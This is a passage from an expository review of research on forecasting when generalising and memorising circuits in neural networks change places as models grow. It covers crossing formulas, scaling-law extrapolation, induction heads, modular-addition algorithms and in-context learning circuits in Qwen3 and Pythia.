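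The researchers fitted the formula to networks of each width and then looked at how β changed with width, but they report no prediction for a width left out of the fit. They could test the trend without new training by estimating it from widths 32 and 256, then predicting the threshold at 512. This would also require trends for α and γ, since each grid has its own values, and the paper describes a trend only for β.

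An error in β would affect a forecast of training steps more than a forecast of width. Suppose that the memorising predictor compresses to 100,000 bits and that β is 0.3. Ignoring the generalising predictor's own cost, the penalty is proportional to 100,000^0.3, or about 32. If the forecaster's β is 10% too high, the penalty is 41% too high, and with α = 0.5 the predicted number of training steps doubles. If β halves with every 400 units of width (an invented rate), the same 10% error moves the predicted crossover by only about 55 units.

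That assumes the exponential decline continues. If it does, β approaches zero as width grows and the complexity penalty vanishes, so a very wide network should memorise almost from the start whenever memorising has the lower loss. Three widths are too few to show whether this happens or whether β levels off first.

### When the rivals share parts

The formula gives each strategy its own complexity and evidence, treating the two as separate but competing. Nguyen and Reddy (2024) support this view in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*. They found that the memorising and generalising circuits in a small transformer were largely independent, and that a scaling law for memorisation determined the task-diversity threshold.

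Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reached a different conclusion. They trained a two-layer transformer on handwritten characters from 12,800 classes, each with a fixed label. Each sequence contained two labelled characters, then an unlabelled character from the same class as one of the two. The transformer could copy the right label from the sequence, which is the in-context strategy, or recall it from training.

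To see which strategy a network used, the researchers swapped the two labels in the sequence. At first the network mostly followed the swapped labels, so it was copying. Later it gave the original label, but only if that label appeared somewhere in the sequence. The network therefore ended up with a hybrid strategy, recalling the label from training but still needing to find it in the input. This differs from the memorising predictor that Wurgaft and colleagues use for classification, which ignores the sequence completely.

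The two strategies shared the network's second layer but competed for the first. When Singh and colleagues replaced the second layer of earlier checkpoints with the one from the end of training, the switch from copying to the hybrid happened as before. The change was in the first layer, where the attention heads (the parts that move information between positions) stopped attending to the previous position and began attending to the current one.

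Sharing also let one strategy help the other form. On data that only the in-context strategy could solve, the network got stuck for a long time. It learned quickly when the researchers gave it the second layer of a network that had finished training on the original data. A second layer from a network trained only on data suited to the hybrid also worked if they took it after about 10 to 32 million sequences. Earlier and later versions didn't help. Once the hybrid had fully formed, the in-context strategy no longer appeared, even on data that allowed both.

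This is a problem for forecasts that measure each circuit alone. If a forecaster timed the in-context strategy on data that permits nothing else, much as Song and Ye time memorising on random labels, the strategy would seem very slow to form, yet on the original data it is the first to dominate. The formula avoids this error because its parameters come from networks that can use both strategies. But its complexity penalty stays fixed throughout training, so it can't account for a half-formed strategy making its rival easier to learn. A larger network might also have space to build the two strategies separately, so both the help and the competition between them could weaken with size.

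Singh and colleagues provide a little evidence about size. The in-context strategy took much longer to fade in a 12-layer transformer than in the small one, and didn't fade completely during the run. This seems to conflict with the trend in β, but the larger model also trained on longer sequences, and depth isn't the same as feed-forward width. A minor difference in the data can also remove the crossover. When the labelled character was exactly the same image as the unlabelled one, instead of another drawing from its class, the small model kept the in-context strategy and the large one showed no sign of losing it.

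### Four strategies and two thresholds

A forecast based on two strategies also fails if there are more than two. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, sequences in which the probability of the next symbol depends only on the current one. Each task was a chain over ten symbols with its own table of 100 transition probabilities.

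A network can generalise by counting how often each symbol occurs, or by counting which symbol follows which. It can also use either kind of count to identify a chain from training and then recall that chain's table. This makes four strategies, and the number of training chains determines which ones the network goes through:

| Training chains | Order of strategies |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | Generalises from single symbols, then memorises using single symbols, then memorises using pairs |
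| About 94 to 7,000 | Generalises from single symbols, then generalises from pairs, then memorises using pairs |
| More than about 7,000 | Generalises from single symbols, then generalises from pairs and probably stays there |

Gibson and colleagues traced the circuits by cutting one connection at a time and measuring how much the output changed. The pair-based generaliser is an induction head, a circuit also found in language models. It finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and checks what came next. The pair-based memoriser condenses all the pairs in the sequence into a single vector that identifies the chain, and a later feed-forward layer turns this vector into a prediction. The memoriser needs both layers of the network, so measurements on one-layer models could miss it.

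The lower threshold depends on which circuit forms first. When the researchers slowed only the learning of the induction head, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorising by telling the network which chain it was seeing, the threshold rose tenfold. Of 64 runs with 94 chains, some learned the induction head early while others hadn't learned it after 50,000 steps, and few fell in between. Near this threshold, a forecast should give the probability of each outcome, because a blend formula fitted to all the runs together would give an average share for each strategy that might not match any of the runs.

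The upper threshold appears to come from limited capacity. Gibson and colleagues measured how long the pair-based generaliser lasted before memorising overtook it. This time grew so steeply with the number of chains that their fitted curve becomes infinite at about 7,000 chains. Extrapolating instead from the fraction of chains the networks memorised gives about 5,000.

In a simplified model containing only the pair-based memorising circuit, the number of chains at which memorising lost its advantage grew roughly exponentially with the dimension of the identifying vector, up to about 100 dimensions. Removing one hidden layer from the part that decodes the vector cut this number tenfold, while adding one to the part that builds the vector made almost no difference. Total parameter count may therefore be a poor measure of size for this forecast, because it doesn't show where the parameters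 are.

Exponential growth would make the crossover size easier to predict. If ten times as many chains require 20 more dimensions, a twofold error in the threshold shifts the predicted crossover by only about six dimensions. The same error would shift it much further with Huang and colleagues' threshold, which changed slowly with width. However, the simplified model omits the induction head, and nobody seems to have tested whether the full transformer follows the same curve.

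The two accounts also disagree about what happens with very many tasks. In the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues, a network eventually switches to memorising if doing so gives any loss advantage, although the wait may be enormous. If Gibson and colleagues are right about capacity, a network trained on more than about 7,000 chains never switches. Training for longer is a slow way to settle this, because their fitted curve implies that, apart from an offset, the wait with 6,300 chains is about 25 times as long as with 3,500. They acknowledge that the loss keeps falling slowly above the threshold, so some of these networks might still memorise.

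Wurgaft and colleagues expect that it would be straightforward to extend their formula to four strategies by also modelling which counts the network uses. That would help when small models already show all the strategies that matter, but a forecaster would have no predictor to put in the formula for a strategy that appears only in larger models.

A formula fitted to outputs could correctly predict that a larger model will generalise without showing whether it does so with an induction head or with the circuit that a smaller model uses to memorise. Gibson and colleagues found that the circuit they had traced for pair-based memorising could also generalise, given enough training chains and a vector of at least about 100 dimensions. When they prevented a transformer of about that width from forming an induction head, it still went through the same four kinds of behaviour.

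## Extrapolating a crossing beyond the sizes measured

To predict a crossover size among larger models, a forecaster has to measure both circuits in small models and extend the two curves until they meet. This is harder than extending either curve alone, because small errors in the curves can cause very large errors in the predicted crossover size.

### The crossing formula

Suppose the number of epochs that each circuit takes to learn falls as a power of model size P. One circuit takes A × P^(−a) epochs and the other takes B × P^(−b). At the crossover size P* the two times are equal, so

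log A − a × log P* = log B − b × log P*

and therefore

log P* = (log A − log B) / (a − b)

Let A be ten times B, so that log₁₀ A − log₁₀ B = 1, and let the exponents be a = 0.50 and b = 0.40. Then log₁₀ P* = 1 / 0.10 = 10, which puts the crossing at 10 billion parameters. The crossing moves to about 0.2 billion if a is really 0.52, and to about 3 trillion if a is 0.48. A small error in a shifts log P* by roughly that error times log(A/B) / (a − b)², so halving the gap between the exponents makes the shift four times as large.

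The example is somewhat unfair to forecasters. It changes a while holding A fixed, and A is the learning time of a network with one parameter, which nobody measures. In a real fit, a steeper line still has to pass through the data, so an error in a comes with a partly compensating error in A. It is better to start from a size P₀ in the middle of the measured range:

log(P* / P₀) = log R / (a − b)

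Here R is the ratio of the two learning times at P₀. If the measurements centre on 10 million parameters, R is 2 in the example. Changing a by 0.02 now moves the crossing to about 3 billion or 56 billion parameters, depending on the direction of the change. The same change alters the predicted learning time at 10 billion parameters by only 15%, so a forecaster could predict both curves quite well at that size and still miss the crossing by a factor of three to six. An error of 10% in R would move the crossing by a factor of 2.6.

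Even an error of 0.02 is optimistic. With three model sizes spread evenly over a factor of ten and a random error of 5% in each measurement, each exponent has a standard error of about 0.03. The 95% interval for the gap then runs from about 0.02 to 0.18. The corresponding interval for the crossing starts near 0.4 billion parameters and ends far beyond any network anyone could build. If the interval for the gap includes zero, the forecaster can't rule out that the curves never cross.

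For curves of other shapes, the difference between their slopes near the crossing replaces a − b. The laws that Song and Ye fitted did so badly near their prime limit because the two curves touch there and have equal slopes.

### When the experimenter sees only the total

A related problem arises in scaling experiments that record only a model's total loss. A widely used formula, from a study nicknamed Chinchilla, has one term for limited model size and another for limited data:

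loss = A × P^(−α) + B × T^(−β) + E

T is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data. Many laboratories give every model the same number of tokens per parameter, so T rises in proportion to P. The Chinchilla exponents are about 0.34 and 0.28, so the first two terms then shrink at almost the same rate, and many different pairs of A and B fit the results about equally well. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, prove that the condition number of the fit for A and B, a measure of how strongly it amplifies errors in the data, grows as the inverse square of the gap between the exponents.

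They tested the consequences on models of 5 million to 77 million parameters. One design used 12 fixed ratios, from 1 to 5 tokens per parameter, while the other combined 10 model sizes with 12 dataset sizes in a grid. The fixed-ratio fits explained more of the variance in the runs they were fitted to (98.5%, against 95.3% for the grid). On models left out of the fits, they explained less (83.7% against 93.2%), and their typical error in the loss was larger (0.237 against 0.156). The grid gave the better prediction in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons.

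That last figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because the comparisons repeat the fitting procedure on the same training runs. In a separate comparison with equal numbers of runs, the grid won between 57% and 81% of the time, depending on the formula. On ten sets of results published elsewhere, it won about half the time. The proof, which concerns models that all share one ratio, doesn't depend on these percentages, but the practical benefit of a grid is still uncertain for larger models.

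A crossover size is defined for fixed training data. If every small model in the sample was trained on data in proportion to its size, the forecaster has to separate the effect of size from the effect of data, which is what fixed-ratio fits do least well. Song and Ye time each circuit in its own training runs, so they don't need to split a total into two terms, but the error in the crossing formula remains.

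### Predictions at sizes left out of the fit

*Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (Wang and Kanamori, 2026) provides the closest measured case in which the better of two options changes as models grow. The paper examines how many times a language model should go through a scarce collection of text. In the main experiments, 80% of the training tokens came from a fixed pool of 100 million tokens and the rest from general web text, so more passes also meant longer training. Too few passes left the model undertrained, and too many raised its loss on unseen text from the same collection.

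On a collection of formal mathematics and code, models of 50 million parameters had a loss 0.007 nats lower with sixteen passes than with eight. (A nat is the unit of loss computed with natural logarithms.) At 80 million parameters, eight passes were better by 0.104 nats. At 520 million, eight passes were better by 0.52 nats in one experiment and 0.51 in another, and were better in all twelve pairs of runs.

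The rivals here are training choices, not circuits, and Wang and Kanamori warn against calling the rise in loss memorisation without an experiment that isolates the cause. The mathematics is the same, though. In their model, extra passes bring a benefit and a penalty, and the penalty grows relative to the benefit as P^q. Two options therefore change places at

log P* = (log benefit − log penalty) / q

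with the benefit and penalty both scaled to a model of size 1. The exponent q takes the place of a − b. Since the penalty's relative size can only grow, any two options change places at most once. This follows from the formula and needn't be true of circuits. (Huang and colleagues found two crossover sizes for one dataset.)

Wang and Kanamori also tested, in hindsight, whether a simple version of the model could pick the best number of passes at a size left out of the fit. They fixed q at 1 and fitted only models of 35 million and 50 million parameters:

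| Text | Predicted best at 80M | Measured best at 80M | Predicted best at 520M | Measured best at 520M | Extra loss at 520M, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 24 | 24 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mathematics and code | 8 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 0.074 |
| Biomedical papers | 16 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 1.435 |
| Court decisions | 24 | 24 | 8 | 12 | 0.058 |

All four predictions were right at 80 million parameters, about 1.7 times the largest size in the fit. At 520 million, more than ten times the largest size in the fit, all three predictions were wrong. Two of these errors had little effect, but the one for biomedical papers was serious. Adding the 80-million-parameter models to the fit changed none of the three predictions.

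A more flexible formula, which allowed the effects of size and repetition to level off, didn't solve the problem. It fitted the small models' losses on biomedical papers to within 0.003 nats. At 520 million parameters it chose correctly for mathematics and code, but its choices for biomedical papers and court decisions raised the loss by 0.854 and 0.658 nats. Wang and Kanamori prove more generally that even a perfect fit to the smaller models doesn't limit how much the differences between options can change at a larger size.

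A narrow interval for the fitted value of q can be misleading. For biomedical papers, the models of 35 million to 80 million parameters gave q = 1.31, and resampling the random seeds gave a range of 1.29 to 1.33. Adding the 520-million-parameter models lowered q to 0.75, with a range of 0.73 to 0.77. The first range measured the scatter between seeds accurately enough, but it didn't include the error from a formula that stopped fitting at larger sizes.

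### Two crossover sizes from saved predictions

In a later experiment, Wang and Kanamori saved their predictions for models of 200 million parameters before training any of them. The main formula, fitted to models of 35 million to 80 million, predicted that, of seven options, eight passes would be best for biomedical papers and twelve for court decisions. Twelve was best for both, and eight passes on the biomedical papers was 0.038 nats worse. The test was not completely blind, because the researchers had already seen the 520-million-parameter results when they developed the formulas.

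They don't report crossover sizes, but we can calculate them from the saved formula. It predicts the size at which twelve passes lose their lead to eight:

| Text | Forecast from 35M, 50M and 80M | Forecast from 35M and 50M only | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers | 199 million | 226 million | Between 204 and 517 million, probably near 240 million |
| Court decisions | 256 million | 279 million | Twelve still ahead at 517 million |

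If we locate the crossing by interpolating between the two measured sizes, the forecast for biomedical papers is only about 15 to 20% too low. That is a good result for a crossing at about three times the size of the largest model in the fit. For court decisions, the same formula is wrong by at least a factor of two. Twelve passes still led at 517 million parameters in six of seven seeds, although the average lead was small. Two cases are too few to establish a hit rate, but they show that one method can perform very differently on two similar problems, even over a short extrapolation.

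### A law for when induction heads form

For one circuit, extrapolation across model sizes appears to work well because size makes so little difference. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, studied when a language model forms the induction heads that Gibson and colleagues traced in small transformers. They showed each model a random sequence twice and measured how strongly its attention heads looked back to the token that had followed the current one the first time. During training, this score stays near zero for a while and then rises abruptly. The start of the rise is the onset:

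updates at onset = e^13.26 / (batch size^0.37 × context size^0.62)

The batch size is the number of sequences in each weight update, and the context size is the number of tokens in a sequence. At a context size of 1,024, the law gives an onset after about 2,800 updates for a batch size of 16 and about 780 for a batch size of 512. The measured averages over three seeds were about 3,200 and 810.

The fit covers 35 models, from 50 million to about 7 billion parameters. The correlation between the predicted and observed number of training tokens was 0.986. This makes the fit look better than it is, because the number of tokens is the number of updates multiplied by batch size and context size, and those two factors appear in both the prediction and the observation. In a stricter test, the researchers fitted the law to four fifths of the models and predicted the number of updates for the rest.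 The law explained 77% to 93% of the variance, depending on which fifth they held out.

When Aoyama and colleagues added model size to the law, the exponent on size was −0.003 (p = 0.97), with a 95% interval from −0.130 to 0.125. Over a 140-fold range of sizes, an exponent within that interval could still shift the onset by a factor of nearly two in either direction. They trained models only up to 350 million parameters. The larger ones came from Pythia, a family of openly published language models that all used the same batch and context size. The held-out groups also mixed small and large models, so the study doesn't test whether a law fitted only to small models would predict the large ones, though it probably would, given the tiny exponent.

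The law successfully predicts when one circuit forms, but forecasting a crossover also requires a learning-time curve for a rival circuit. In the crossing formula, the law would supply one curve, with an exponent close to zero. The crossover size would then depend on how the rival's learning time changes with model size, which Aoyama and colleagues didn't measure. Even with both curves, the forecast would show only which circuit the network learns first. The in-context strategy that Singh and colleagues studied, for example, dominated first but later faded.

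### Forecasts of abrupt abilities

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast (2026)* concerns the same circuit, but its forecasts are for individual training runs. It treats an earlier internal change as a warning that induction heads are about to appear, and it gives an interval with each forecast. To measure how often the warning is false, the researchers created runs in which the ability couldn't develop, either by removing the data it needs or by changing the architecture. They report a top score in a preregistered blind test. This is a higher standard of testing than anything in the work on circuit crossovers. However, the warning comes from the run itself, so the method can't forecast anything about a large model until someone starts training it.

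Forecasts across model sizes are subject to more chance variation. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns (2026)* compares Pythia models that differ in their random seed. At the smaller sizes, some seeds learned to complete a repeated pattern and others never did. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten seeds learned it. The probability that a run acquires the ability therefore rises with size, and there is no single threshold. An experimenter with only one run at each size could place the change at too small or too large a model.

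How researchers score an ability also affects how predictable it looks. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the chance of getting each token right rises from 50% to 80% and then to 95%, the chance of a correct answer rises from 0.1% to 11% and then to 60%. The per-token score gives useful information much earlier. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models (2025)*, a survey, describes some forecasts that use such finer scores and others that use simpler tasks as an early guide to harder ones. It reports that early scaling laws often missed sudden jumps, and that abilities that appear suddenly are harder to predict than others but not wholly unpredictable.

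Each circuit's share of the logits is the natural finer score, but it wouldn't help predict the crossing if the share followed a different curve at larger sizes.

According to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Owen found in 2024 that he could predict average performance on a large collection of tasks, but not performance on individual ones. Averaging lets jumps on different tasks cancel out. A crossover forecast usually concerns one task and one pair of circuits, so it can't benefit from this averaging.

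### What a crossover forecast should have to pass

Nobody appears to have put a circuit crossover forecast through a complete test of this sort, but the steps are fairly clear:

1. Choose the task, the meaning of "overtake", the training budget and the target sizes before training any of the larger models. Some targets should be at least ten times the largest size in the fit, because success at 1.7 times told Wang and Kanamori little about what would happen at ten.
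2. Fit several formulas to the small models and save the answer from each. For the best number of passes at 200 million parameters, the four saved fits of Wang and Kanamori ranged from 7.7 to 14.8 on biomedical papers and from 10.1 to 16.3 on court decisions. The measured best values, 11 and 12, lay inside both ranges. (The curves through Huang and colleagues' two thresholds disagreed far more about 2,600 addition examples.)
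3. Train several seeds at every size, including the targets. If the generalising circuit wins in 80% of runs at some size, three seeds will all favour it about half the time, and the experimenter will see no sign of the other outcome. Ten seeds will all favour it only about 11% of the time.
4. Give an interval for the crossover size that covers the disagreement between formulas as well as the scatter between seeds, together with a probability that there is no crossing below the target. The score should reward narrow intervals, or a forecaster could pass by always answering "between 0.2 billion and 3 trillion".
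5. Repeat this on many tasks, including some where no crossing occurs. Otherwise a method that predicts a crossing everywhere would never pay for its false alarms.

The forecast also has to beat a simple baseline, such as predicting that the circuit that leads in the largest measured model will still lead at the target size. For a task where a crossing does occur, a second baseline could place it at a fixed multiple of the smallest size at which the network can store its training data.

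Simple baselines can be hard to beat. Wang and Kanamori used their small models to shortlist three of the seven repetition counts for each collection before training at 520 million parameters. Both shortlists contained the best count and did much better than reusing the count that was best at 80 million parameters, which would have raised the loss by 0.854 nats on biomedical papers and 2.492 on court decisions. But a fixed list of 8, 12 and 32 passes, which didn't use the small models' curves, did just as well for both collections. Kricheli and colleagues cite a similar result from DataDecide, a 2025 project in which eight kinds of scaling law failed to beat a baseline that used only one model size.

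## Whether the two-circuit picture holds in language models

A forecasting method could work on modular addition and still fail on language models, because it relies on features of the small tasks. In those tasks, one circuit memorises and the other generalises, with no circuits in between, so accuracy on unseen inputs shows which is stronger. Which circuit is stronger changes as networks grow, and training runs long enough, usually with weight decay, for the balance to settle. All of these features are doubtful in language models. Even in modular addition, accuracy doesn't always identify the circuit.

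### Clock and Pizza

Two networks can generalise perfectly with different circuits. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers on addition modulo 59 and found two main algorithms. The Clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had already recovered, places the inputs on a circle and adds their angles. The Pizza algorithm uses the same circle but averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle.

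An ordinary clock face shows how averaging can give the answer to a sum modulo 12:

1. For 1 + 3 = 4, the midpoint between hours 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, which is half the answer.
2. For 0 + 4, the midpoint lies in the same direction but closer to the centre.
3. For 7 + 9, which is also 4 on a clock, the midpoint lies in the direction of 8, exactly opposite 2. All the sums with the answer 4 therefore fall on one line through the centre, and the network only has to recognise the line.
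4. For 5 + 11, again 4, the two hours are opposite each other and the midpoint is the centre itself, where the lines for all the answers meet. The network can't tell which answer is right.

For a single frequency, the logits for a candidate answer c are

Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is 0.87 for 1 + 3, 0.5 for 0 + 4 and 0 for 5 + 11. The Clock has to multiply features of the two inputs, which attention can do. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which a network's ordinary layers compute easily. These layers can double the angle, turning "direction 2" into "answer 4", using the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t.

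Using several circles compensates for the weak spot at the centre. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a Pizza network, it got 32.8% of the sums right. With three circles it got 91.4% right, and with six it got them all. Since accuracy couldn't distinguish the two algorithms, they measured how much the correct logit depended on the gap between a and b. On a scale from 0 (complete dependence) to 1 (none), a typical Pizza network scored 0.17 and a typical Clock network 0.85.

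Varma and colleagues' measure counts only waves in a+b−c towards the generalising circuit. The Pizza circuit's extra factor averages 2/π over all pairs and its square averages one half, so a pure Pizza circuit would have only about 90% of its logit norm in those waves. It would therefore fail their 95% test for a network that only generalises, and the remainder would look like memorising.

That error could also change with model size. Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer networks of widths 32 to 512 in which they could weaken attention by blending it with a uniform average over positions. The networks used the Clock when attention was strong and the Pizza when it was weak. The attention strength separating the two rose with width, so widening a network just above that boundary could switch it from the Clock to the Pizza. An experimenter using Varma and colleagues' measure might then report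 a shift towards memorising in networks that had memorised nothing.

Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width helps the ordinary layers more than it helps attention. But their map leaves out many networks. Only 34% of the one-layer networks and 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in circles. The others used lines or more complicated curves, and their algorithms are mostly unidentified.

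### One algorithm or several

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of a single algorithm, modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 12 leaves 2 when divided by 3, it is 2, 5, 8 or 11. If it also leaves 3 when divided by 4, it must be 11. A prime modulus such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors, so each frequency instead picks out a group of answers that are close together on its own circle, and the right answer is where the groups overlap.

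The theory implies that the number of frequencies needs to grow only as the logarithm of the modulus, and the trained networks followed this pattern. The researchers also replaced individual neurons with the waves the theory predicts. In networks with one to four layers, accuracy usually stayed at 100%, although later layers of transformers needed an additional type of wave.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* and argue that the Clock doesn't arise naturally in practice. They reanalysed one Clock network and one Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, they grouped first-layer neurons by frequency and found that each group's activity formed a flat disc, the shape produced by averaging two points on a circle. They also proved that the Clock's angle sum can't appear in that layer if each neuron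 adds one wave in *a* to one wave in *b* and treats the inputs symmetrically.

This is good evidence about the first layer, but it doesn't explain why the two networks' outputs depended so differently on the gap between a and b. Later layers could process the same disc differently. Even if both networks follow the same abstract algorithm, a forecaster still needs the parameter norm and learning time of the particular circuit, and these could differ between versions.

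*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* also reports a sharper change with depth. Simple networks with one hidden layer and no trainable table of input vectors used every available frequency, a number equal to about half the modulus. Networks with more hidden layers used far fewer. Adding a trainable table had the same effect without extra layers, so depth is only one possible cause. The researchers don't know why either change reduces the number of frequencies.

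### Many partial rules

Varma and colleagues say that performance on unseen sums changes so sharply because modular addition has no circuits between the memorising and generalising ones. In realistic settings, they expect many families of circuits, each handling part of the job, such as spelling, grammar or arithmetic. Those families would vary widely in learning speed and efficiency.

Efficiency is also harder to define in language models, because no single circuit predicts all the training data correctly. A grammar circuit may determine that the next word is a noun but not which noun, so it makes little sense to ask what parameter norm the circuit needs to produce a given logit for the correct word.

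Arithmetic can also be built from partial rules. In addition modulo 66, a wave of frequency 11 gives only the answer's remainder after division by 6, which leaves 11 of the 66 possible answers. Networks trained on this task were more likely to learn frequencies that, like 11, divide the modulus exactly. A single wave of this kind works as well on new sums as on those seen in training, so it isn't memorisation, but it can't determine the full answer alone.

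Ordinary addition can also be split between two rules. For 38 + 45, one rule could narrow the answer to between 80 and 89, and another could give the last digit, 3. A model with only the size rule would have to guess among ten candidates and would be right about 10% of the time. Adding a last-digit rule that was right half the time would raise its accuracy to about 50%, and a perfect last-digit rule would raise it to 100%. Someone who assumed there were only two circuits might read this rise from 10% to 100% as a generalising circuit slowly overtaking a memorising one, even though the model never had a memorising circuit.

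Larger models might also gain circuits that don't compete with each other. Varma and colleagues compare their account with a 2023 theory by Michaud and others, in which a model consists of many small algorithms and larger models learn more of them. If that theory is right, a forecaster would often need to predict when a new circuit first appears, which requires measuring something other than the balance between two existing circuits.

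### The same parts in Qwen3, with a different balance

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) compared one mechanism across four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 language model. Each prompt contained twelve short sentences, each followed by one of two labels, and then a thirteenth for the model to label. If the labels are nonsense words, the model can learn their meaning only from the prompt.

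Gao and Gao tested the attention heads in the upper half of each model one at a time. They replaced each head's output at the end of the prompt with its average over many prompts, then measured the change in the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. They found the same kinds of parts at every model size. "Readers" attend to the labels of earlier sentences in the same class as the new one and copy them. "Brakes" lower the margin, partly by counteracting a bias towards the most recent label. A "gate" is a direction in the model's internal activity that indicates that a label has appeared more than once and makes the readers more active.

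Swapping meaningful labels separates two influences on the answer. Suppose the sentences are about animals or food. In one version of the prompt each sentence has the natural label, and in the other the words "animal" and "food" change places. A model that follows the examples should use the swapped labels, while a model that follows the words' meanings should not. Half the sum of the two margins measures the pull of the examples, and half their difference measures the pull of word meaning:

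| Parameters | Readers, out of heads tested | Brakes | Pull of the examples (nats) | Pull of word meaning (nats) | Margin with swapped labels (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 70 of 288 | 13 | 1.07 | 1.10 | −0.03 |
| 1.7 billion | 48 of 288 | 13 | 1.72 | 1.58 | +0.14 |
| 4 billion | 89 of 640 | 56 | 2.87 | 2.52 | +0.35 |
| 8 billion | 103 of 640 | 32 | 3.90 | 2.85 | +1.05 |

As models grow, the parts stay the same, but the examples gain influence relative to word meaning. In these measurements, the examples overtake word meaning between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Interpolation puts the crossover at about 0.7 to 0.8 billion, but this estimate is very uncertain because the interval for the swapped-label margin at 1.7 billion includes zero.

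This may be the closest thing to a circuit crossover in ordinary language models, though the two competing pulls aren't neat circuits. The pull of the examples comes mainly from the readers, while the pull of word meaning runs mostly outside the heads that Gao and Gao traced. Some brakes also weaken the pull of word meaning, and their combined effect grew from 1.7 nats in the smallest model to 4.0 in the largest. Measuring only the two pulls would miss this third influence.

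Gao and Gao wrote down their predictions before running the comparison across sizes. They expected the model with 1.7 billion parameters to have a negative margin with swapped labels, which would put the crossover above that size, but the measured margin was slightly positive. They also expected the brakes' combined effect on the correct answer to rise with every step in size. It rose from 0.8 to 1.2 and then 3.8 nats, but fell to 3.3 in the largest model. They predicted that strengthening the gate by its natural amount would clearly help at every size, but at 4 billion parameters it did not clearly help. Their broader prediction, that the swapped-label margin would rise with size, was correct.

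A straight line fitted to the swapped-label margins of the three smaller models, with size on a logarithmic scale, predicts a margin of 0.47 nats for the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters. The measured margin was 1.05 nats, so the prediction had the right direction but was less than half the measured size. Three points don't justify much confidence in any curve, and the largest model was only twice the size of the next largest.

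Models of different sizes have the same kinds of parts, and those with the same number of layers also share specific parts. The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters both have 28 layers, and their strongest brake is the same head in the same layer. The two larger models have 36 layers and share their five strongest readers. Gao and Gao can't tell whether this similarity comes from the starting weights, the order of the data or the task.

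Parameter count alone doesn't determine whether the readers appear. The smallest Qwen3 model developed them and learned the task, but the 1-billion-parameter model in OLMo-2, a family of openly published language models, did neither. The two families differ in their training data and methods, so a crossover size measured in one family may be wrong for another.

A part can also be missing from a small model because its training data don't require it. Gao and Gao trained transformers of 3.4 million parameters on an artificial version of the task. The models learned readers but no gate. The researchers then changed the data so that reading the labels was useless unless one of them had repeated. Four of the five new models learned the task, and all four developed a gate. If the researchers had compared only the original small models with Qwen3, they could easily have attributed the gate to size.

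### Circuits that look different

Researchers often describe a circuit as a diagram of connections between model components. Comparing these diagrams across model sizes can suggest a change of mechanism where none exists. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In the copying task they used, the model sees A B C D and later A B C, and should predict D. They drew the tokens from common or rare parts of the vocabulary and ran an automated circuit search three times for each of five conditions in each model.

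The search returned different connections for common and rare tokens, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger. But connections found with one set of tokens also worked for the other sets. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches under the same condition also returned different sets of connections for what was apparently the same computation.

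The researchers checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to copy from the prompt when given one cue and to recall a memorised pair when given another. The tests found different connections and computations for the two rules. This is encouraging for crossover research because the rules resemble the rival strategies in in-context learning.

Bayat Makou and colleagues compared conditions within each model, not across model sizes, so their result doesn't show that the mechanism stays the same as models grow. It does show that different circuit diagrams aren't enough to prove that the mechanism changed. Connections can't be transferred directly between models with different numbers of layers and heads, so a comparison across sizes should test whether the same intervention has the same effect, as Gao and Gao did.

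The design of the attention layers makes such comparisons harder. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared Pythia with Qwen2.5, the predecessor of Qwen3. In Pythia each attention head has its own keys and values, the internal signals that determine where a head looks and what it copies. In Qwen2.5 groups of six or seven heads share them. Venkatesh removed heads in order of importance and counted how many removals it took to do 80% of the possible damage on three tasks:

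| Model | Choosing the right name in a sentence | Completing a repeated pattern | Recalling facts known to every model in the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million | 5 | More than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The difference between the families is much larger than any consistent trend with size. Venkatesh concludes that attention design predicts a circuit's concentration better than parameter count does. However, the families also differ in their training data and recipes, and only models matched on both could isolate the effect of attention design. The counts also aren't quite comparable, because removing a shared set of values disrupts every head in its group.

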